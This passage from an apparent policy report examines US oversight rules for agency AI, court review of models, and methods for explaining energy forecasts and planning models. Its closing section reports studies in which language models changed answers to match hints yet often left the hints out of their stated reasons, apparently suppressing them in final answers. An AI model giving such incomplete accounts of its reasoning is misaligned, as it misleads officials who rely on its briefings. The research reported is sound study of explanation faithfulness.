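US federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. The memorandum includes effects on critical infrastructure and public safety, so a system can be high-impact without deciding anything about an individual. The first premise of the argument is therefore considerably weaker in the US than in Europe.

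For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, train its users and provide human oversight suited to the risk. People affected by individual decisions should have a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements (Froude 2026, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*). The budget office issued another memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025, but it concerns the neutrality of language models that agencies buy. Froude still treated the high-impact definition as current policy in September 2026. Agencies marked 445 of the 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 federal inventory, or about 12%, as high-impact (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

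Agencies classify their own systems, which has led to a dispute over the Department of Homeland Security's border surveillance towers. The towers detect people, vehicles and animals and send alerts to agents. M-25-21 presumes that such uses are high-impact. Froude reports that the department replied that the towers are not high-impact, because the AI only signals the presence of something it has learned to recognise, and a human reviews the output before acting.

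Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, considers this a loophole. Agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. She also claims more broadly that nobody can review an AI output without being influenced by it. The point about the towers is stronger, because a reviewer who rechecks alerts still cannot check what the system never flagged. The broader claim goes too far, since it would make almost any tool an official reads a principal basis for what the official does next.

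The memorandum's wording favours Froude in one respect. Its test is whether the output is *a* principal basis, which allows for others, including an agent's own judgment, so a person's approval cannot settle the question. The department would have a better case if it could show that agents often act without alerts or regularly find good reasons to ignore them. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement would not be a defence.

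### How American courts review models

A memorandum from the budget office instructs agencies, but outsiders generally cannot sue to enforce it. They can challenge many agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which forbids "arbitrary" and "capricious" action. The agency has to give reasons and show that the record supports them, whether it relied on a forecast from a neural network or a spreadsheet.

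Judges are wary of second-guessing technical predictions. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that courts should be especially deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. Caputo observes that even when courts look at the substance of a decision, they often judge whether it is plausible rather than correct. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a dispute involving emissions modelling: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

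Courts' deference to an agency's model has limits. In *Columbia Falls* (1998), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency over a laboratory test it used to model how toxic waste from aluminium smelting would leach from a landfill. Measurements at a real landfill had shown more contamination than the test predicted, and the court found that the model had no rational relationship to what it was supposed to represent. Someone challenging an AI forecast on the same ground would need comparable evidence, and there may be very little of it for a winter peak that happens once a year.

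The Supreme Court has recently changed other parts of this law. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes, but the ruling did not change how courts review agencies' factual predictions. In June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the long-standing rule that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. That makes it clearer whom to blame for a decision, but it may also make it harder for an expert regulator to contradict the White House.

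Caputo wants courts to defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI. An agency would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing and versions, and an important enough update would trigger a new public process. A judge could then check the quality of the audit without rebuilding the model. The proposal would suit energy forecasts because one audit can serve many decisions, although someone would still have to check each year's inputs. Caputo recognizes that more procedure would be a burden. A recent revision of a single air-quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and had a 200-page preamble.

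### The rules applied to the standby power station

Suppose that the ministry pays to keep the station on standby without noticing the 5 GW of data centres that its forecast wrongly includes.

The AI Act would probably do little about this in an EU member state, because the forecast concerns a purchase and is probably not a safety component. If a regulator disagreed and the tool had entered service before December 2027, the ministry could have until August 2030 to comply. Either way, it would not have to carry out a fundamental-rights assessment under Article 27 or provide an explanation under Article 86. GDPR Article 22 would not apply because the decision is not about a person.

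Electricity law would be more useful. An EU government that wants to pay for reserve capacity must base its case on a probabilistic assessment of whether supply is adequate. If the national assessment finds a problem that the Europe-wide one does not, the government must explain the difference and submit its assessment to ACER, the agency for the EU's energy regulators, for an opinion. Five extra gigawatts would be a large difference to explain. These rules would apply whether or not AI produced the forecast.

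The closest US equivalent is the energy secretary's power to order a power station to run in an emergency. The Department of Energy has used it since 2025 to keep ageing plants open. A forecast that formed a principal basis for such an order could well be high-impact because of its effect on the grid. The department would then have to test the model and train its staff, unless it granted a waiver or argued, as Homeland Security does, that a person made the decision. In court, the outcome would depend heavily on the record. Evidence that the department knew the data centres' opening dates and ignored them would damage its case, but a judge would be unlikely to discover the point if nobody had raised it.

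In the UK, Articles 22A to 22C would not apply either. If the system operator had produced the forecast under an Ofgem licence, Ofgem could ask whether it had met its licence conditions, and following Ofgem's advice to compare models might have exposed the gap. Otherwise the main legal protection would be *Tameside*. The minister should have asked whether the risk of a shortfall justified the cost, and the entire case for paying rested on the forecast being 5 GW above an average winter. A minister who never asked why it was so high would be at some risk of losing in court, particularly if the court accepted Huq's argument. The minister would probably win if competent officials had given a plausible but wrong answer to that question.

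Someone would also have to bring the case, perhaps a rival generator that wanted the contract. The usual time limit for judicial review is three months, so a challenge to an October decision could reach the court in January, when the station would already be on standby.

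## How explanations of forecasting and planning models are produced

An explanation is information about why a model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. For example, a minister might ask why the winter forecast is 5 GW above average. Ofgem wants explanations to suit their audience but lets each organisation choose the method. This choice matters because two methods can give different numbers when explaining the same forecast, even if neither contains a mistake.

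Suppose that data centres now account for only part of the 5 GW. The ministry's modellers run the forecasting model four times.

| Inputs | Forecast peak |
|---|---|
| Average weather, no new data centres | 55 GW |
| Cold weather only | 57 GW |
| Data-centre growth only | 56 GW |
| Both | 60 GW |

Cold weather alone adds 2 GW and data centres alone add 1 GW, but together they add 5 GW. The remaining 2 GW is an interaction, which appears only when both inputs are present. A reviewer should want to know about it because data centres generally need less cooling in cold weather, so the model may have learned something false.

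Researchers have mostly tested the methods for explaining such forecasts on public datasets, simulations and grid operators' records, without policymakers. That evidence concerns how the calculations work, and whether they help a reviewer is a separate matter. (A language model can also write out reasons for its answer, but that text involves none of these calculations.)

### Models that people can read directly

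Some forecasting models need no separate explanation. A generalised additive model, or GAM, computes its forecast as a sum:

$$\text{demand} = f_1(\text{temperature}) + f_2(\text{time of day}) + f_3(\text{day of the week}) + \dots$$

Software fits each function to past data, usually as a smooth curve, and the reader sees the curves. The temperature curve shows how many more gigawatts the model predicts at 0°C than at 10°C, and a power engineer can object if it slopes the wrong way. To explain a single forecast, the reader looks up the height of each curve at that forecast's inputs and adds the heights.

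Das, Brégère and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection*, note that electricity forecasters have widely used generalized additive models (GAMs) for two decades, for forecasts from a day to a couple of years ahead. A forecaster has to choose the model's terms, which might include a smoothed record of recent temperatures because buildings lose heat slowly. Das and colleagues automate this choice for French demand, but let the software use each input at most once so that people can still read the result. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) builds day-ahead forecasts from separate parts for the last 15 days' demand, temperature and season. A reader can see how much each part adds to the forecast, but small neural networks compute the first two, so it is not easy to see how they arrived at those amounts.

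A GAM with one curve per input could not reproduce the ministry's four forecasts, because 55 + 2 + 1 is only 58. It would need another term for the pair of inputs, and that term would show the suspicious 2 GW. When the inputs vary continuously, a pair term is a surface that software can draw as a contour map. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that common methods learn surfaces too irregular for anyone to check against what they know. Koike restricts each surface to a simple hill-like shape. On six benchmark datasets, the restricted models were about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as GAMs with unrestricted pair terms.

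*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for using readable models. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If the explanation is right 90% of the time, the reader cannot tell which 10% to distrust. A black box also makes it hard to adjust for facts outside the data. For example, an analyst who knows that a steelworks has closed needs to see whether the model already accounts for the closure.

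Rudin also rejects the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records going back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

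This argument is strongest for data with a modest number of meaningful inputs. Demand forecasting usually fits that description, but the satellite images behind Quartz Solar and the free text that Consult processes do not. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability. In its own benchmark of 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, a type of GAM was one of the two best methods for predicting quantities. The benchmark compared readable methods only with one another, so it cannot show how much accuracy a ministry would lose by giving up its neural network. The ministry can find out fairly easily by fitting a GAM to the same data and comparing the two models' errors.

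### Permutation importance

If nobody can read the model, a modeller can shuffle the values of one input at a time and measure how much the model's error rises. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced this method, called permutation importance, in 2001. The modeller takes past records with known demand and measures the model's average error. They then shuffle the temperatures, so that each day gets some other day's temperature, and measure the error again. If the average error rises from 1 GW to 3 GW, temperature has an importance of 2 GW. After repeating this for every input, the modeller can give the reader a list of inputs ranked by importance.

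The list describes the model's behaviour across all the records, so it cannot explain why this October's forecast is high. It also doesn't show whether cold raises or lowers demand, even if temperature has a large score. A partial dependence plot shows how the average forecast changes with temperature. To draw the curve, the modeller sets the temperature to −5°C in every record, averages the resulting forecasts, and repeats this at other temperatures.

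Both procedures create records that could never occur, such as a July afternoon with January temperatures. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model that has to make predictions about pregnant men. They also ran simulations with known input effects. When two of the ten inputs were strongly correlated, neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees) ranked that pair above three other inputs with the same effect, and often above an input with a 20% larger effect. This happened because shuffling required the models to make predictions for combinations absent from their training data. A linear model trained on the same data kept the right order.

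Hooker and Mentch recommend alternatives such as retraining the model without the input, or shuffling the input's values only among otherwise similar records. Retraining takes longer, and its results partly describe the new model. Shuffling temperatures among similar dates measures only what temperature adds to the information in the date. Modellers who keep the original method can at least use a statistical test from *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) to detect scores that unrealistic records have made unreliable.

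### Local surrogate models

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complex model's predictions for cases similar to the one being explained. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the standard method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The software first describes the case in components that a person can understand, such as the presence of particular words in a document. It then creates many variants by switching components off at random, and runs the complex model on each. It fits a linear model to the results, giving more influence to variants that resemble the original case. The reader receives a short list of components, each with a positive or negative weight.

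Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. The accuracy score could not have revealed this. A tool that sorts consultation responses could make the same kind of error.

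Because there are only two components, the ministry's four forecasts cover every possible variant. If LIME weights them equally, it attributes 3 GW to cold weather and 2 GW to data centres. If it gives nearly all the weight to the variants closest to the actual forecast, the figures approach 4 GW and 3 GW. The modeller chooses how quickly the weight falls with distance, often without a firm basis. The surrogate can also differ from the forecast it is meant to explain, and with equal weights it gives 59.5 GW instead of 60 GW. LIME can measure how well the surrogate fits, and a reviewer should ask for that figure.

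### Shapley values and SHAP

Like LIME, Shapley values are a form of feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. They come from game theory, where they offer a way to share a payoff among players who contributed different amounts. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

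Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that excludes input *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the forecast when the model has only the inputs in *S*. The square brackets contain the change in the forecast when *i* joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs there are two orders, so each counts for half.

| Order | Cold weather adds | Data centres add |
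|---|---|---|
| Cold weather first | 57 − 55 = 2 GW | 60 − 57 = 3 GW |
| Data centres first | 60 − 56 = 4 GW | 56 − 55 = 1 GW |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 GW | 2 GW |

The reader usually receives a bar chart that starts at 55 GW, adds 3 GW for cold weather and 2 GW for data centres, and ends at 60 GW. The formula gives each input half of the interaction between them, so the reader cannot tell from the chart that the two interact.

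The chart also does not show what would happen if an input changed. Removing cold weather lowers the forecast from 60 to 56 GW, a drop of 4 GW, although its Shapley value is 3 GW. Removing only the data centres lowers the forecast by 3 GW, although their Shapley value is 2 GW. Suppose the reviewer learns that the data centres will not open until the summer. Subtracting their Shapley value gives a forecast of 58 GW and, with a standard deviation of 2 GW and dependable supply of 59 GW, a 31% chance of a shortfall without the standby station. Running the model once more gives the right answer for this purpose, which is a forecast of 57 GW and a 16% chance of a shortfall.

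Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed Shapley values into a general method called SHAP. They showed that SHAP is the only additive attribution method with three properties: the attributions add up to the forecast, a missing input receives nothing, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. These are sensible requirements for dividing up a forecast, but they do not make an attribution a prediction of what would happen after a change.

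Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP averages the model's output over values the input might have taken. Ideally these values fit the known inputs, so that a missing January temperature is drawn from other Januaries. To simplify the calculation, software often treats the inputs as independent and draws from the whole year, which creates unrealistic records, as permutation importance does. For a linear model with independent inputs, if each degree of cold adds 0.5 GW to the forecast and the day is 6 degrees colder than average, SHAP attributes 3 GW to the cold.

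The number of input groups doubles with each added input, so calculating exact Shapley values for 20 inputs requires about a million forecasts. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of groups. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear model, but it sets the weights so that the model's coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

### Gradients, attention and counterfactuals

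Software can quickly compute a neural network's gradient, which is how fast the forecast changes when one input changes slightly. The gradient alone can be misleading. If every electric heater is already at full power, another degree of cold doesn't raise the demand forecast, so the gradient for temperature is zero even though heating accounts for much of the demand.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the actual inputs:

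$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The actual inputs are *x* and the baseline inputs are *x*′. As α goes from 0 to 1, the inputs change from those for an average winter with no new data centres to those for the forecast winter. The attributions add up to the difference between the two forecasts. In practice, calculating them takes 20 to 300 runs of the network, far fewer than calculating exact Shapley values takes when there are many inputs.

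If the ministry's model moves smoothly between its four forecasts, with the interaction growing in proportion to both inputs, integrated gradients also give 3 GW and 2 GW. In other cases, integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose a wind farm can generate 3 GW but its cable can carry only 1 GW, so 1 GW reaches the grid. Starting from a baseline of no wind farm and no cable, integrated gradients credit the cable with the whole gigawatt, while Shapley values split it equally between the wind farm and the cable. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use an abstract version of this example, concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

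Attention weights take even less computation to obtain, because many modern networks already calculate them. A transformer, the design behind most large language models and many recent forecasting models, repeatedly calculates how much weight to give each part of its input. Software can display these weights as a heat map over the past month's demand, with larger weights shown brighter. But *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as only a proxy for importance. A large weight on last Monday's demand does not show whether that demand raised or lowered the forecast.

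A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change in a model's inputs that would produce a different result. The modeller chooses that result, such as a forecast of 59 GW (the dependable supply), and software searches for the change. If the same smooth model applies, the forecast falls to 59 GW when a third of the planned data centres fail to open in time, or when they all open but the winter temperature is only three-quarters as far below average as assumed. Which change is smaller depends on how the modeller weighs data centre openings against temperature. The data centre explanation is probably more useful to a ministry, because officials can ask developers about opening dates but cannot alter the weather.

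### What makes time series difficult

A model that forecasts demand from past demand can have thousands of inputs, many of them nearly identical. Demand at 5 p.m. yesterday closely resembles demand at 6 p.m. yesterday and at 5 p.m. the day before. Shuffling the values for one hour while leaving the others unchanged produces a jagged, unrealistic demand history. Shapley values may spread the credit so thinly over similar hours that none looks important. Modellers therefore usually group hours into days or weeks and explain the groups, which makes the result easier to read but hides the effect of any single hour.

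The choice of baseline can change the explanation even when the model and forecast stay the same. Compared with an average winter, the explanation attributes 2 GW of the forecast to data centres. If the ministry instead uses last winter as the baseline, and last winter was just as cold as the one being forecast, the starting point is 57 GW and the explanation attributes all 3 GW of the difference to data centres and none to cold weather. Both explanations are correct, but a minister who sees only one could easily draw the wrong lesson about data centres. Average demand over the whole year would be a worse baseline for a forecast of the winter peak, because the explanation would attribute most of the difference to the season.

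A standard GAM assumes that demand keeps responding to weather and the calendar as it did in the past. That assumption fails when households start saving energy or buy new appliances. The adaptive version that Das and colleagues use multiplies each curve by a weight and updates the weights every week as new data arrive. If the weight on temperature rises from 1 to 1.1, a 3 GW temperature effect becomes 3.3 GW. An explanation from December may no longer describe the model in January, so a reviewer needs to know which version of the model produced the explanation.

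A probabilistic forecast contains many numbers that could be explained, but most methods explain only one, such as the median. Suppose uncertainty about data centres increases the forecast's standard deviation from 1 to 4 GW but leaves the median at 60 GW. An attribution of the median would assign zero to this uncertainty, even though it raises the chance of a shortfall with the standby station from 16% to 40%.

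One remedy is to apply the Shapley formula to the probability itself. With a standard deviation of 2 GW, the four forecasts imply chances of a shortfall without the station of about 2%, 16%, 7% and 69%. The formula attributes 38 percentage points of the increase from 2% to 69% to cold weather and 29 to data centres. Removing the data centres, however, would reduce the chance by 53 points, from 69% to 16%, so the gap between the attribution and the effect of the change is much wider than it was for gigawatts. Another option is to use a model whose whole predicted distribution is readable from the start. *From Distributional to Quantile Neural Basis Models* (2025) does this for electricity prices with models related to GAMs.

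### Explaining pretrained forecasting models

Pretrained time-series models learn from large collections of unrelated data and can then forecast a new series without further training. Hertel and colleagues tested two, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, on a year of electricity demand in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, where demand typically peaks at about 14 GW. The models forecast each hour of the next day. Chronos-2 was off by 156 MW on average and TabPFN-TS by 163 MW, compared with 150 MW for a transformer trained on almost nine years of local data. All three used recorded weather instead of weather forecasts, so their errors would be larger in real use.

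These models can run with parts of their input missing, so researchers don't need to fill the gaps with invented values. Hertel and colleagues divided past demand into four periods and added temperature, sunshine, and a marker for Sundays and public holidays, making seven groups of inputs. They then ran each model with all 128 combinations of these groups and calculated each group's exact Shapley value. When every group was missing, they used average demand over roughly the previous year. An explanation took about five seconds for Chronos-2 and six minutes for TabPFN-TS.

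| Input | Share of total attribution, Chronos-2 | Share of total attribution, TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Past demand | 89% | 87% |
| Sundays and holidays | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Temperature | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Sunshine | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Giving Chronos-2 the three weather and holiday inputs reduced its average error by 27%, from 214 to 156 MW, even though their shares are small. The shares are averages over the whole year, while weather and holidays matter most on particular days, such as when the temperature changes sharply. The shares also measure how far each input moves the forecast, not how much it improves accuracy.

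The two models reached similar forecasts in somewhat different ways. TabPFN-TS relied on the marker to predict lower demand on Sundays, whereas Chronos-2 mostly inferred the weekly pattern from past demand. Explanations of single days were more informative than the yearly shares. On 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas holidays, Chronos-2 forecast too little demand. The marker raised the forecast, but the previous day's low demand lowered it. An operator who saw this could correct the forecast or add an input for school holidays.

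Hertel and colleagues judged the explanations partly by whether they agreed with what engineers already know, for example that cold weather raises demand. They did not test whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions. They explained only the median day-ahead forecast. A ministry that wants to know the chance of a shortfall several months from now would need a different calculation.

### Shadow prices

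A shadow price shows how much a plan's total cost would change if one constraint in the planning model, such as meeting demand or limiting emissions, were tightened slightly. Many solvers, the programs that find the cheapest plan, calculate a shadow price for each constraint along with the plan, so giving these prices to the reader takes little extra effort.

Suppose a ministry needs 4 GW of new dependable capacity. Gas plants cost £50 million a year per dependable gigawatt and batteries cost £51 million. The cheapest plan is 4 GW of gas, for £200 million a year. Requiring one more gigawatt would add £50 million a year, which is the shadow price of the capacity requirement. If planning rules limit gas to 3 GW, the ministry has to buy 1 GW of batteries and the total rises to £201 million. The limit then has a shadow price of £1 million per gigawatt, since relaxing it by 1 GW would save that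 much. Relaxing it by 2 GW would save no more, because the ministry needs only 4 GW.

In linear planning models, the cost rises more and more steeply as a constraint tightens, so a shadow price is reliable only for small changes. The mathematics in *G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, 2026) implies that a large tightening costs at least as much as the shadow price indicates, and a large relaxation saves at most that much.

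*The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) shows that each further cut in emissions costs more. In its model of the European power system, cutting emissions by 80% from 1990 levels costs €165 billion a year, cutting them by 95% costs €207 billion, and cutting them completely costs €246 billion. Each percentage point costs an average of €2.8 billion between 80% and 95%, and €7.8 billion over the last five points. The shadow price at the 95% target must lie between these two averages, so an official who used it to estimate the cost of the last five points would probably get too low an answer.

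### Sensitivity analysis

Shadow prices take the model's assumptions as given, while sensitivity analysis varies them to find which ones the result depends on. The simplest version changes one assumption at a time. Starting from a peak of 55 GW, the ministry would find that cold weather adds 2 GW and data centres add 1 GW. It would miss the interaction between the two, so it might expect a peak of 58 GW in a cold winter with new data centres.

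Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together over their plausible ranges. Its most common results are Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the output (a measure of how widely it spreads) among the inputs. Suppose a cold winter and data-centre growth are independent and each have a 50% chance, so all four forecasts are equally likely. Cold weather alone then accounts for 64% of the variance, data centres alone for 29%, and the interaction for 7%. An input's total index includes its interactions, so it is 71% for cold weather and 36% for data centres. The two totals add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

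A Shapley value explains one forecast, whereas these percentages describe the uncertainty before anyone knows what the winter will be like. A ministry can use them to judge where better information would help most. In this case that may still be data centres, despite their smaller share, because officials can get more information from the developers but cannot know in October how cold January will be.

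According to *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025), Sobol indices require independent inputs and can need a very large number of model runs. Inputs to energy models are often not independent. For example, gas and electricity prices tend to move together. To save time, modellers often begin with the Morris method, which changes one input at a time from many starting points to identify the most influential inputs. They can also train a faster model to imitate the planning model and analyse that instead, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes, but the reviewer then also depends on the imitation being accurate.

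Sensitivity analysis cannot easily find what the modellers left out. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists the criticism that sensitivity analysis does not truly explore structural uncertainty, or uncertainty about the model's design. For example, if a model omits public opposition to new power lines, varying the price of steel will not show how much that opposition matters.

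### Near-optimal plans

A planning model normally returns only the cheapest plan, even if a very different one costs almost the same. In the capacity example without the limit on gas, 4 GW of gas costs £200 million a year and 4 GW of batteries costs £204 million, or 2% more, so the model recommends only gas. If gas cost 3% more, at £51.5 million per gigawatt a year, the model would recommend only batteries. A minister who saw only the first plan might think the analysis had ruled out batteries.

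Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA) looks for such plans deliberately. The modeller first finds the lowest possible cost, then requires every plan to stay within, say, 2% of it. Within that budget, the software looks for the plan with the least gas, then the most gas, and so on for each technology that interests the ministry. The reader receives the plans and a range for each technology. Gas can be anywhere from 0 to 4 GW with a 2% margin, but has to be at least 2 GW with a 1% margin.

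Neumann and Brown looked for plans that cost slightly more than the cheapest one in a model of Europe divided into 100 regions. With an 80% cut in emissions, the cheapest plan expands the transmission grid by 25%. A plan that costs 2% more, about €3.3 billion a year, needs no expansion. For a government facing protests against new pylons, that could easily be worth the money. With emissions cut to zero, Europe could do without onshore wind for 4% more, or without solar panels for 10% more. Every fully decarbonised plan within 10% of the lowest cost included wind power of some kind, hydrogen storage and at least a little more transmission. The cost data date from 2019 or earlier, and batteries in particular have become cheaper since, so the exact percentages are now less reliable than the method.

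The lowest figures in the ranges for onshore and offshore wind may not be achievable in the same plan, because each minimum relies on having more of something else. Neumann and Brown also held costs and other assumptions fixed, so they describe MGA as a complement to sensitivity analysis.

Most versions of MGA also don't measure how many alternatives they have missed. ORACLE does, by approximating the set of near-optimal plans from inside and outside until the gap between the two approximations is small enough. Hajikazemi and Steinke removed its main bottleneck, the step that chooses where to search next. On a European model with eight technologies, that step took the original method more than eight hours by the 94th round, while their version never needed more than seven seconds in 247 rounds.

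Someone still has to choose the cost margin. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), which compares ways of importing fuels made with renewable electricity, allows 10%. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025) cites research that found the UK's past energy system to be 9–24% away from the cost optimum, so a margin of 2% is modest by comparison. How much extra to pay for fewer pylons is a political question that ministers are better placed to answer than modellers. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) links the search to decision-makers' stated values and excludes any plan when an equally different one would cost less.

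## What an explanation does and does not tell a reviewer

The usual argument for explaining AI models to officials is that people cannot oversee what they do not understand. An explanation can make oversight possible only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually did. It must also reveal the errors that matter for the decision, and the reviewer must understand it and act on those errors. Researchers have tested parts of this argument on AI models and on people, mostly recruited online, doing laboratory tasks. None of the experiments described here involved ministers or their advisers.

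### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers test an explanation by its consequences, because the true causes of a model's output are usually unknown. If an explanation attributes a high forecast to cold weather, changing the weather data and rerunning the model should change the forecast.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Gemma-3-27B, a language model, to explain a short animation script. In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of a random-number function. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range but didn't define one here. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, which is good evidence that the names caused it.

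Written reasoning needs slightly different tests. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several, such as inserting an error into the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the reasoning.

A test can also fail an explanation for the wrong reason. In the ministry's 60 GW forecast, the Shapley value of data centres is 2 GW, but removing them lowers the forecast by 3 GW. A tester who expected a fall of 2 GW would call the explanation unfaithful, although its arithmetic is correct. So the tester has to decide beforehand what the explanation is supposed to predict. A language model can also give different answers and explanations each time it runs on the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so a single run proves little.

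### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) began with interviews in which data scientists described what they would count as a disagreement between two explanations. It then compared six explanation methods across four datasets and eight models. The methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

LIME and SHAP can explain the same forecast differently without either being wrong, which lets an official choose between them. For the ministry's forecast, LIME attributes close to 3 GW to data centres if it gives nearly all the weight to similar cases, while SHAP attributes 2 GW. An official who would rather blame the weather can pick SHAP, and a minister who sees only that chart will not know about the LIME result.

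*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare reviewers some confusion, but explanations that agree can still misrepresent how the model works. For example, two methods that both query the model about impossible winters may give the same misleading answer.

### The weaknesses of Shapley values

Shapley values have an appealing mathematical basis, but critics have argued for some years that it doesn't carry over to explanation. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that fixing the mathematical problems with Shapley values introduces new complications, such as the need to reason about cause and effect. For example, to choose how to treat a missing temperature, a modeller must decide whether temperature drives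 the other inputs or merely varies with them.

Shapley values can also mislead a reviewer when the software computes them exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an input can matter to a prediction and still have a Shapley value of zero, while an irrelevant input can have a nonzero one. For example, suppose the ministry's model includes a new cheap-rate tariff for electric heating. In an average winter, the tariff moves demand away from the evening and lowers the forecast peak from 55 to 53 GW. In a cold winter, everybody preheats their homes at the same time, so the tariff raises the peak from 58 to 60 GW. The tariff's Shapley value is the average of −2 and +2, which is zero.

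The bar chart would show cold weather as the cause of the whole 5 GW above the average winter. But without the tariff, the forecast would be 58 GW, and the chance of a shortfall without the standby station would fall from 69% to 31%, assuming a standard deviation of 2 GW and 59 GW of dependable supply. Changing the tariff might cost the ministry less than paying for a power station, but the chart would give a reviewer no reason to consider it.

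*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the misleading results to averaging over every combination of inputs. Counting every combination makes sense in game theory, where any group of players might form, but some combinations of inputs should not count in an explanation. The paper concludes that tools based on Shapley values are fundamentally flawed. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds a proof that cases where Shapley values mislead exist for arbitrarily many functions.

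"Fundamentally flawed" seems too strong. The proof concerns functions with yes-or-no inputs, and it does not establish how often the problem arises in the models that energy forecasters use. Shapley values also divide up a total, as they were designed to do. But a reviewer will naturally read a zero as "this doesn't matter", and a ministry can't rely on a footnote to prevent that misreading.

### Whether a language model's reasons are its real ones

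A language model that drafts a briefing can also write reasons for its recommendation. Those reasons are more text from the same model, not a measurement of how it arrived at the recommendation. Many models also produce a reasoning trace, which is text that works through the problem before the answer.

In the standard experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If the answer changes to match the hint, researchers check whether the model's reasoning trace mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from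 39.7% to 89.9%.

When the hint was an answer someone had suggested, the models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. This kind of hint is the most likely to appear in a ministry. An official who types "the minister is minded to pay for the station" into a prompt may get back a recommendation to pay, with reasons that never mention the minister.

Young also searched the text for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A keyword count can't really establish that, but the gap matters whatever its cause, because an official who receives a briefing will often see only the final answer. The exact rates are also somewhat uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

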